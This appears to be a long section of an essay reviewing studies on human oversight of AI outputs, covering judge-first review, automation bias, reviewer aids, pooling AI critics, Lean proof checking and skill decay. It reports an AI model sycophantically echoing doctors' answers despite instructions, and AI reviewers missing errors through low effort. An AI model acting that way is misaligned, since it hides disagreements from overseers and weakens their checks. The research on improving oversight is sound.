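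The radiologists' responses to disagreements with the AI are more informative. Judging first made these disagreements visible, but the radiologists who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's, or 5% of those where the two had disagreed. They also seemed less inclined to ask for help. When they had reported something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

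### Recent trials with conflicting results

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI system that people have reason to trust gradually breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. They listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They were told the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers controlled its answers, which were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

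Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers expected the second group to catch more errors.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the independent-first group was right 52% of the time and the AI-first group 65%. Doctors had only two options, so being right meant rejecting the AI's answer, and these scores are therefore catch rates. The independent-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse over the experiment, but in the last three blocks they were better than the final ones because doctors gave up right answers they had already recorded.

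Over the whole experiment, the two groups performed about equally well. The effect of the order varied significantly between blocks, but based on the spread of individual scores, the gap in the last block could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −2 to 27 percentage points. This evidence is too weak to show that judging first does harm.

The last block had a second fault. The researchers paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording to give participants another sign that the system had malfunctioned. Participants who noticed the mismatch had a reason to distrust the system whatever it answered, and those who didn't may have begun to doubt their own hearing. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors.

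Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three from each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline (42% of the AI-first group and 33% of the independent-first group).

Participants did become less confident, but largely in their own judgement. In the independent-first group, confidence in the initial answers fell even though their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. If so, that would explain why recording an answer first gave them little protection, since they no longer believed it.

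Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found the opposite. In the trial, 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 descriptions of classroom situations. For each situation, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it, and an answer counted as right only if both matched an expert panel's choices. Two groups received AI recommendations, half of them deliberately wrong. For example, one situation involved a pupil who rarely spoke up but took notes and finished the work, and the wrong recommendation was based on interpreting the pupil's silence as a sign of low engagement.

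| Trainee teachers | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's recommendation first | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| Judged first | 53.5% | 65.2% |

The difference in the middle column is far too large to be chance, but the one in the right-hand column could easily be. Trainees who judged first also copied the wrong recommendation in full less often (26% of the time, compared with 47%). Compared with a third group that worked without AI, trainees who saw a wrong recommendation first did worse, and those who judged first did about as well.

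The participants were students choosing from fixed options, an expert panel defined the right answer, and Yan did not preregister the analysis. But the AI-first group received a reminder to reread the situation before submitting a final answer, so the result can't be dismissed as a failure to make that group think.

Two differences between the trials might explain their results. A trainee teacher who disagrees with a recommendation can reread the description and find the sentence that contradicts it, while a doctor who disagrees about a heart murmur can replay the recording but may only hear the same ambiguous sound. Judging first may therefore help most when people can point to what convinced them. It may also help less when they have heard that the AI is almost never wrong. Neither trial varied these conditions, so both explanations are guesses.

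Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied something closer to everyday use of an AI assistant. Seventy American doctors each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers instructed to collaborate on diagnoses. In the AI-first group, doctors saw the system's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the independent-first group, they answered first and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In both groups, the system could then compare the two sets of answers and critique each diagnosis.

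The AI-first group scored 85% and the independent-first group 82%. The independent-first group's initial answers, made without AI, scored 75%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between the two orders, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The plausible range for AI-first review ran from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better.

AI-first review had a clearer advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would determine a patient's treatment. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on those parts, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 16. But the AI alone averaged 87% overall, so almost anything that made doctors follow it more closely would have raised their scores. The trial did not plant errors in the AI's advice or count how many the doctors caught, and the order that produces the best average diagnosis may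 not be the one that catches the most errors.

In the trial, the AI also anchored on the doctor's answers when it received them first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them while forming its own. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had received the doctor's answers beforehand. The overlap in next steps rose from 24% to 52%. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

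If the AI has access to a doctor's judgement, it can repeat that judgement, and the doctor can mistake the repetition for a second opinion. This would also hide the disagreements that judging first is supposed to reveal. A simple remedy, in principle, is for the software to generate the AI's answer without access to the reviewer's and keep it hidden until the reviewer has finished.

### When the order can help

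Whether independent-first review can help depends on the reviewer. For outputs the AI gets wrong, let h be the probability that the reviewer would reach the right answer unaided, and let s be the probability that they would keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it. The reviewer then catches a fraction of about h × s of the AI's errors.

In this hypothetical example, the expert is right 80% of the time on these outputs and the outsider 10%. Both at first keep 60% of their right answers, and a better procedure raises that to 90%.

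| Reviewer | h | Catch rate if s = 0.6 | Catch rate if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 48% | 72% |
| Outsider | 0.1 | 6% | 9% |

The same improvement in procedure raises the expert's catch rate by 24 percentage points and the outsider's by three. Even an outsider who never gave way to the AI would catch only 10% of the errors. Whether the reviewer judges before seeing the AI's answer mainly affects s, while h depends on what the reviewer knows and how hard the case is.

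The formula is an approximation. It leaves out reviewers who start with a wrong answer and correct it because something in the AI's answer makes them look again. It also leaves out approvers who reject an output because it seems wrong, without knowing the right answer.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) provide real values for h and s in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. They asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, with and without an AI system. The AI was wrong in 154 readings. The endoscopists were right in 70 of these without the AI, so h was 0.45, and in 50 of those 70 they were also right with the AI, so s was 0.71. The formula predicts that they would catch 32% of the AI's errors. They actually caught 36%, because in five other readings they were wrong without the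 AI but right with it.

The same approach gives a rough idea of how much the order can change s. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately were right about a sixth as often as people without AI (8% compared with 49%), which corresponds to an s of 0.16. With cognitive forcing, s was 0.55. The trainee teachers who judged first did better still. About 10% of their answers changed from right to wrong after a wrong recommendation, so they kept roughly four in five of their right answers.

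People are also more likely to keep their first answer when they were sure of it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists classified mammograms and, four weeks later, reconsidered them with the AI's output and their own first answers in front of them. They changed about a quarter of the classifications they had little confidence in, but only 3.6% of those they had been most confident in. This fits the heart-sound trial, in which participants lost confidence in their own answers and then gave up many that were right.

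People can also keep a judgement but abandon the decision that should follow from it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees classified breast images and recommended what to do next. Even when their classification was correct and the AI's estimate was wrong, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. Reviewers who judge first should therefore record both what they see and what they would do.

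An approver's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to h, because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Without AI, the endoscopists were right in 73% of the readings that the AI got right, but in only 45% of those it got wrong. The four experts among them did no better than the others on the AI's errors (43% compared with 46%), though the experts' figure is based on only 42 readings.

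Sometimes the person and the AI make the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment that included consultations in which an AI made diagnoses that the physician could not see. In 19 of the 47 consultations where this hidden diagnosis was wrong (40%), the physician independently gave the same wrong diagnosis. If these physicians had then seen the AI's answer, it would have seemed to confirm theirs. When physicians could see the AI's suggestions, they shared its error in 57% of the consultations where it was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance.

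Tests with only two options make reviewers look better than they are. Someone who knows nothing about heart sounds and guesses by tossing a coin has an h of 0.5. With an s of 0.6, that person would catch 30% of the AI's errors. If they ignored the AI altogether, they would catch 50%, almost as many as the independent-first group caught in the last block. They would also reject half of the AI's right answers, but the AI gave no right answers in the last block.

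Guessing succeeds less often when there are more options. A guesser would be right about one time in ten on the meals, and one time in 16 on the combinations of teaching plan and reason. The site manager with the pickling job has no list of options, so to guess the missing item, the manager would have to think of calcium gluconate gel unprompted. We can therefore infer very little from two-option tests about how an outsider would do on an open-ended draft.

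Suppose the manager judges first and lists precautions before opening the AI's assessment. The list has gloves, face shields and ventilation, but no gel. The AI's draft includes all of these and adds an eyewash station, which the manager had forgotten. The comparison makes the draft look even better, so the manager signs with more confidence.

A supervisor who has handled pickling acid and writes a list before reading the draft would probably put the gel near the top, then notice at once that the draft lacks it. If the same supervisor read the draft first, they might miss the gap, just as the experienced mechanics overlooked missing causes in the diagram of car faults. Independent-first review could be especially valuable for catching such omissions because it gives experts something to compare the draft with. This is an inference, since none of these trials tested omissions from a long document.

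### What it costs

Encouraging people to keep their answers also makes them keep wrong ones. In 240 of the endoscopists' readings, the AI was right and the endoscopist had been wrong without it. The endoscopist was still wrong with the AI's help in 154 of these, or 64%. That is close to the 71% of right answers that endoscopists kept when the AI was wrong. They seem to have been only slightly more likely to change their answers when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

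The trade-off in judging first gets worse as the AI improves or the reviewer knows less. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images alone and then, three months later, with an AI that was right 95% of the time on the main diagnosis. When professors had initially disagreed with the AI and still rejected its answer, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior trainees. A procedure that made the trainees keep their own answers more often would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

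Whether to judge first therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the veterinary study, judging first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it produces more right answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If a missed error does ten times as much damage as a rejected right answer, the threshold falls to about 5%. Among the trainee teachers, judging first raised accuracy by 16 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by one when the AI was right, which puts the threshold at about 6% even if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The small losses in both studies are uncertain, so these thresholds are too, but an organisation could do the same calculation with its own figures.

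Judging first took little extra time in these experiments. The veterinary radiologists spent about three minutes per image on average in either order. Everett and colleagues measured 688 seconds per case when doctors judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%.

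But in these tasks the reviewer had to reach a diagnosis anyway. Someone who has to write a 20-page risk assessment before reading the AI's version has done the whole job, and the organisation has saved nothing. A quicker approach would be to write down, before opening the draft, the few things it must contain or the decision the evidence seems to support. That might take five minutes and would keep much of the benefit for reviewers who know the field. Independent judgement may also help people keep their skills, which would justify some extra time.

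Reviewers may resent having to judge first. The veterinary radiologists who did so found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its assessment immediately. This difference too could be chance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, which would help explain why these radiologists so rarely changed their minds. People who see the step as a formality may also start entering any answer just to move on.

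An organisation could catch more errors by having someone other than the reviewer resolve the disagreements. Suppose the expert from the table reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is. The expert's first answer will be right on 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and wrong on 190 of the 950 correct ones. If the expert resolves the disagreements alone and keeps 60% of those 40 right answers, the expert will catch 24 errors. If a colleague resolves every disagreement correctly, the colleague will catch all 40, but will have to look at about 230 outputs.

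The same rule would be almost useless if the outsider reviewed first. The outsider's first answer would be right on only five of the 50 outputs the AI got wrong, and wrong on 855 of the 950 it got right. The colleague would have to review nearly everything, so the organisation would do better to give the colleague the work from the start.

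## Whether AI assistants and automatic checks can make up for missing knowledge

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer does little for an outsider who doesn't know the right answer. An AI assistant might help more by supplying the missing knowledge, and research on scalable oversight is based on that hope. But people may also accept the assistant's mistakes.

### People with help repeat the model's mistakes

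Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited online. The items resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or which statements about a culture were true. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models often get wrong. For each form of help, three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

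Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that participants couldn't simply pick the answer it was most confident in. In the other form of help, Gemini 3 Flash split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Participants could edit those answers and had to supply the rest. The model then either split up any unresolved questions or combined the answers into a final response for the participant to review.

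| Help | Right overall | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

People with either form of help did considerably better on the items the model got right, but lost about two-fifths of their right answers on the items it got wrong. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so neither form of help made much difference to the overall figures.

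With a better model, the gains and losses would not cancel out. Suppose Sonnet were wrong on only 50 of 1,000 items and people responded to its candidate answers as they did here. Their overall accuracy would rise from 74% to 80%, but they would be right on only 10 of the 50 items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 18 if they had worked alone. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this loss and conclude that the assistant had improved its oversight.

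Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons. They ran the three conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that people were randomly assigned to them. Even if the people who got help were less careful to begin with, that can't easily explain both columns, because carelessness is unlikely to have improved their results on the items the model got right. A harder problem is that "wrong" in the table refers to answers the models gave on their own, which sometimes differed from the advice that people saw.

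The candidate answers were persuasive even when they were wrong. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of deception tasks, and 16% of the time when comparing two chatbot replies. They would have done better choosing at random. Either the rationales misled people, or whatever led the model to the wrong answer also led people to it.

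In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and the three people who worked alone all agreed. Three others saw both answers. According to one rationale they saw, the report tried to obscure the real basis for the trade. All three called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the people who worked alone.

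Gemini chose the smaller questions, which were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in the cultural tasks it also answered 96% of them itself. For one pair of chatbot replies, its questions were which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and it picked the same reply for both. All three people who worked with Gemini agreed, whereas the three who worked alone had all preferred the other reply. Similarly, the site manager with the pickling job could get a dozen sensible questions about gloves and ventilation, all answered, but none about first aid for hydrofluoric acid.

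Results varied widely by task. On questions about when law or medicine treats groups of people differently, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. People were outsiders here, since on their own they answered 38% of the held-out test questions correctly, while Sonnet answered 84%. With Sonnet's candidate answers, people reached 69%. They gained by accepting its answers, and would have gained more by always doing so. On factual questions that normally require a web search, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points. The assistant couldn't search, and people who saw its suggestions may have searched less themselves, though nobody recorded who searched.

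### Knowing whether to believe the person or the model

People working alone and Sonnet were about equally accurate, with 625 and 653 right answers per 1,000 items, but they often failed on different items. Only people were right on 127 items, and only Sonnet was right on 155. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 780.

Shi and colleagues tried to achieve this gain automatically, mostly by choosing whichever answer had higher confidence. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, they averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than always using either the people or the model, whichever was better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, had gained only 0.4 points out of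 a possible 8.9.

Stated confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Consistency could also mislead. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, so a rule that relied on consistency chose Sonnet's answer. One rule for combining people's answers with Gemini's always chose Gemini's, so it got all 418 items wrong on which people could have corrected the model.

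A second model would not have been a good replacement for the people. In seven of the eight sets of tasks, the people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. This supports keeping people in the process but keeping their judgement separate from the model's. A specialist could settle the disagreements, as in the previous section, but would then have to review at least 282 of every 1,000 items.

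### An assistant that quotes the case file

Law students who reviewed debt cases with an AI assistant did much better. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Court staff must first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court there to build an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the papers support the date of the last payment.

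The assistant's language model first extracts quotations and tables from the case file. Software then searches for each of them in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation based on the passages that remain, and the reviewer can open the page that each one comes from. This check makes it hard for the model to invent a passage, though it can still misread one. If the model finds too little evidence for a requirement, it flags the requirement for a person to examine. Overlooking a page therefore often leads to a false alarm, which the reviewer can resolve by finding the page, rather than a defect that goes unnoticed.

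The 66 students were new to this work. They had 80 minutes of training, then up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers randomly chose who had the assistant. With it, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster.

The detailed results allow a rough calculation for the five of seven requirements that some cases failed. On those five, students without the assistant caught about 75% of the defects and wrongly objected to about 14% of what was in order. With the assistant, they caught about 84% and wrongly objected to about 8%. Since both rates improved, the students had not simply become more or less willing to object. The fall in false alarms is the firmer result, because there were only 89 defects across all the reviews and six of the eight additional catches involved a single requirement, that creditors not ask for more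 than they had in their original complaint.

Those defects were the creditors' mistakes. The assistant made its own mistakes on roughly 7% of requirements. The students caught most of these, but did slightly worse on them than students without the assistant. Shi and colleagues found the same kind of harm, but here it was much smaller than the gains.

It is unclear why the harm was so much smaller. The assistant was right far more often than the models in the larger study, and the students had been trained for the task. Worledge and colleagues designed the quotations to make mistakes easier to catch, but they didn't test a version without them. The time savings fit their reasoning, because checking a quoted line takes much less time than finding it. Students saved 30–34% of their time on four requirements that involved searching many pages for particular facts, but only 7% on one where they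 already knew where to look.

All the students also had an explicit list of requirements, which the court's own procedure lacked. Legal scholars and court staff had written the list, so the students didn't have to know what to look for. In a sample of 92 cases, the court had granted judgment in every one, though six had defects serious enough to prevent it. Students without the assistant rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects. They had more time than the court's staff and may have been readier to reject, so the difference can't all be credited to the list. But a list helps with omissions in particular, because a reviewer who must find proof of the last payment will notice if it is missing.

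### Reasons that persuade

Many AI assistants give reasons instead of quotations, and flawed reasoning might alert a reviewer to a wrong answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

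Spitzer and colleagues' figures don't clearly show that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated it 30% of the time, and those who saw the diagnosis alone repeated it 25–31% of the time. GPT-4 also did slightly better when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of 20 cases right compared with 15. Among cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, showing the reasoning had no significant advantage. It may have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept good advice.

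The list of five seems to have done real harm. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists still repeated it 63–80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities, much as the mechanics did with the pruned diagram of car faults. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, so these percentages are rough.

Step-by-step reasoning has an inherent weakness as a warning of a wrong diagnosis. In this experiment, the model wrote the reasoning to lead to the diagnosis it gave, so a wrong diagnosis never came with a correct explanation. A radiologist looking for a contradiction between the two would not have found one.

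Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether seeing more of an AI's workings helps people reject its errors. They asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. They accepted right advice more often (75% vs. 70%) but rejected wrong advice less often (36% vs. 42%).

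The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, but people still took agreement as a sign that the advice was right. Disagreement between the verdicts didn't change what people decided. Written explanations made people more accurate overall, again because they accepted more of the right advice. They rejected wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

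*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. The paper reports that people using the interface found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Evidence that the approver can check

An aid's usefulness seems to depend on whether it gives the approver something to test the answer against. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment by Jain and others, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict. Someone who sees only the evidence has to reach their own conclusion.

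Reviewers tend to recognise an error once they look at the evidence for it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers, which checked short financial briefs for a wrong figure that the researcher had planted. The reviewers had a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. In all 20 reviews where the AI opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The misses occurred because the AI put too little effort into looking. The experiment had no human participants, but the programmers in the silent-defect study also usually recognised the evidence once they had produced it.

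A flag can prompt people to look again even if it contains no evidence. In some of the tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a suggestion directed people to the passage they needed. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports a larger effect among five reviewers of AI-made video advertisements. With AI flags on the screen, the majority of reviewers judged that the product looked wrong in 58% of 280 scenes. Reviewers who couldn't see the flags marked 26% of scenes on average.

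It is unclear how many of the additional objections were right, since the only standard was the reviewers' own verdicts. The reviewers didn't accept every flag. They rejected 153 of the 187 about pronunciation, which anyone can check by replaying the clip. The flags may also have kept people alert. Without flags, one reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the same reviewer marked about 60% of scenes at both the start and the end.

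Splitting a task into smaller questions can also lead people to evidence, if they can look up the answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long reading passages and 10 points for factual searches. It didn't help them detect deception, apparently because the smaller questions asked what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

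In the same study, seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy on these difficult questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Unlike in the later study, people did not become less accurate where the model was wrong, perhaps because they got few answers right without help.

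An assistant that argued persuasively that the pickling assessment is thorough would therefore do little for the site manager, who can't judge the argument any better than the assessment itself. If the assistant instead quoted the supplier's data sheet on the missing gel, the manager would only have to compare two documents, not judge the chemistry. However, the assistant could still fail to open the data sheet.

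### Pooling several AI reviewers

If one AI reviewer overlooks an error, another may catch it. In Litvak's test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the best of 11 systems caught 71 and the weakest caught 30. The systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't catch any more errors, so the benefit came from using different systems. The best system cost about 30 cents per paper, so most organisations could afford to use several.

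But the systems tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the 11 systems together would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. Instead, they missed seven, all of them omissions. One paper, for example, no longer included its preregistration details (preregistration is a public plan filed before a study) or its statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing information, but none of the systems flagged it.

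Pooling also gives the approver a lot to read. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, about 364 per paper, though many must have overlapped. The best single system made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. The other comments may also have been valid, since the papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't measure how many were. An approver who couldn't judge the original work would have to assess hundreds of criticisms of it. If the approver dismissed half of the valid ones, the catch rate would fall from 93% to about 47%.

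An AI critic therefore helps an outsider most when each criticism comes with a quick way to check it. For example, someone with no training in psychology can check whether the sample sizes in a paper's text and table match, but would need that training to judge whether the study's design can support its causal claim.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can now settle nearly everything a reviewer once had to judge. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, a proof assistant dating from 2013 that spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking of their work. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in Lean's formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from what came before, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is.

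A recent example involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

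People still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right claim. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. It states that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but a person has to read that statement and the underlying definition of the zeta function to decide whether they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

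The theorem's formal statement is far less to read than its proof, but checking it takes knowledge of both number theory and Lean. For example, Lean's mathematical library treats one divided by zero as zero, so a formula can have a value where a mathematician would call it undefined. A statement that looks right on paper may then be false, or true for a trivial reason.

A file that only defines a hypothesis can pass Lean's checks as easily as one that proves it. In a thread in the Lean community's chat archive, someone who had posted a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis conceded not having fully understood "how Lean handles domain restrictions". They had since posted a rebuilt version, which they described as proving the hypothesis and "not just a def". This suggests that the first version had only defined it. A file can also assume what it is supposed to prove, but Lean can list a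 proof's assumptions, so an informed reviewer will find that quickly.

A checked proof is more trustworthy when someone other than the prover wrote the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes adding the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. An AI that proves a statement from the library can't choose a wording that makes its task easier. The same precaution would help in ordinary work, where an AI that drafts a document often also proposes the criteria for judging it.

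Few approvers have a precise statement of what they want. Programmers can write such a specification for some software, but proving that the code meets it doesn't show that the specification is correct or complete. If the specification for the club's accounts in the silent-defect experiment had left out refunds, a computer could have proved that the faulty code met it.

For the pickling assessment, a simple program could compare the draft with the supplier's data sheet and block its release until it included every first-aid item on the sheet. Nobody on site would need to know chemistry, but someone who did would have to write the rule, keep it up to date and decide what else it should cover, because the data sheet doesn't mention that this job is in a basement with one exit. A company with a single chemist could protect a hundred sites this way, but a gap in the rule would affect all of them.

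## What happens to skill when AI does the practice work

One chemist's rule can protect a hundred of a company's sites, but writing it takes a chemist with years of experience around acids. Most skilled approvers learned their work before AI did much of it. The veterans in the mammography experiment had practised for more than 15 years on average. AI now does a growing share of the work they learned from. Skilled people could lose abilities they no longer use, and newcomers could fail to develop them. The evidence for these two losses comes from different kinds of study, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

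### How people learn to recognise hazards

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers went through particular cases with them and worked out which signs they were responding to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with twenty years on an adult ward might have found them reassuring.

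Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use the nurses as an example of skilled intuition, which they regard as a form of recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts' successes, while Kahneman had spent his studying errors of judgement, but they agreed on two conditions for such skill. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them, which takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. People who lack that opportunity can still have strong intuitions, which feel no different from skilled ones.

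Acid work easily meets the first condition, because the word "pickling" on a job sheet is a reliable sign of danger, but the site manager has never had the chance to learn what it means.

Practice helps only with the kinds of cases it includes. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and consider it the rule among professionals. Auditors who are good at checking money owed to a firm may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The number of cases a person needs also varies widely. Chess masters are thought to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and to need about 10,000 hours to learn them, whereas a child needs far fewer than thousands of examples to learn to tell dogs from cats. Nobody seems to have estimated the number for hazard assessments.

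Some of this experience can be second-hand. Klein and others studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually considered only one course of action and didn't need a second. They drew on patterns from more than a decade of fires, and could notice signs that a house was about to collapse. Kahneman and Klein suggest that the commanders had also imagined many fires while thinking and talking about the job. Near misses and colleagues' stories may be valuable because they also let people learn from more failures without anyone else being hurt.

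People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Approvers get feedback that is nearly as misleading. Suppose one pickling job in 500 leads to a burn. A site manager could sign fifty assessments that omit the gel and have a 90% chance that nobody gets burned on any of those jobs. Each uneventful job would seem to confirm that the assessment was sound. Workers who do the pickling get much better feedback. They see acid eat through a glove, hear from the foreman about the splash that nearly reached someone's face, and walk past the tube of gel every morning.

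An approver doesn't necessarily learn much from catching errors either. In the earlier example, the approver caught 20 of the 50 errors, all of a kind they already knew how to recognise. The 30 they missed would have taught them more, but they hear about a missed error only if it causes visible trouble and somebody traces the trouble back to it.

### Why automation weakens its own supervisors

Bainbridge made the classic argument about practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the control work from human operators. Designers typically automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the system and take over when it failed.

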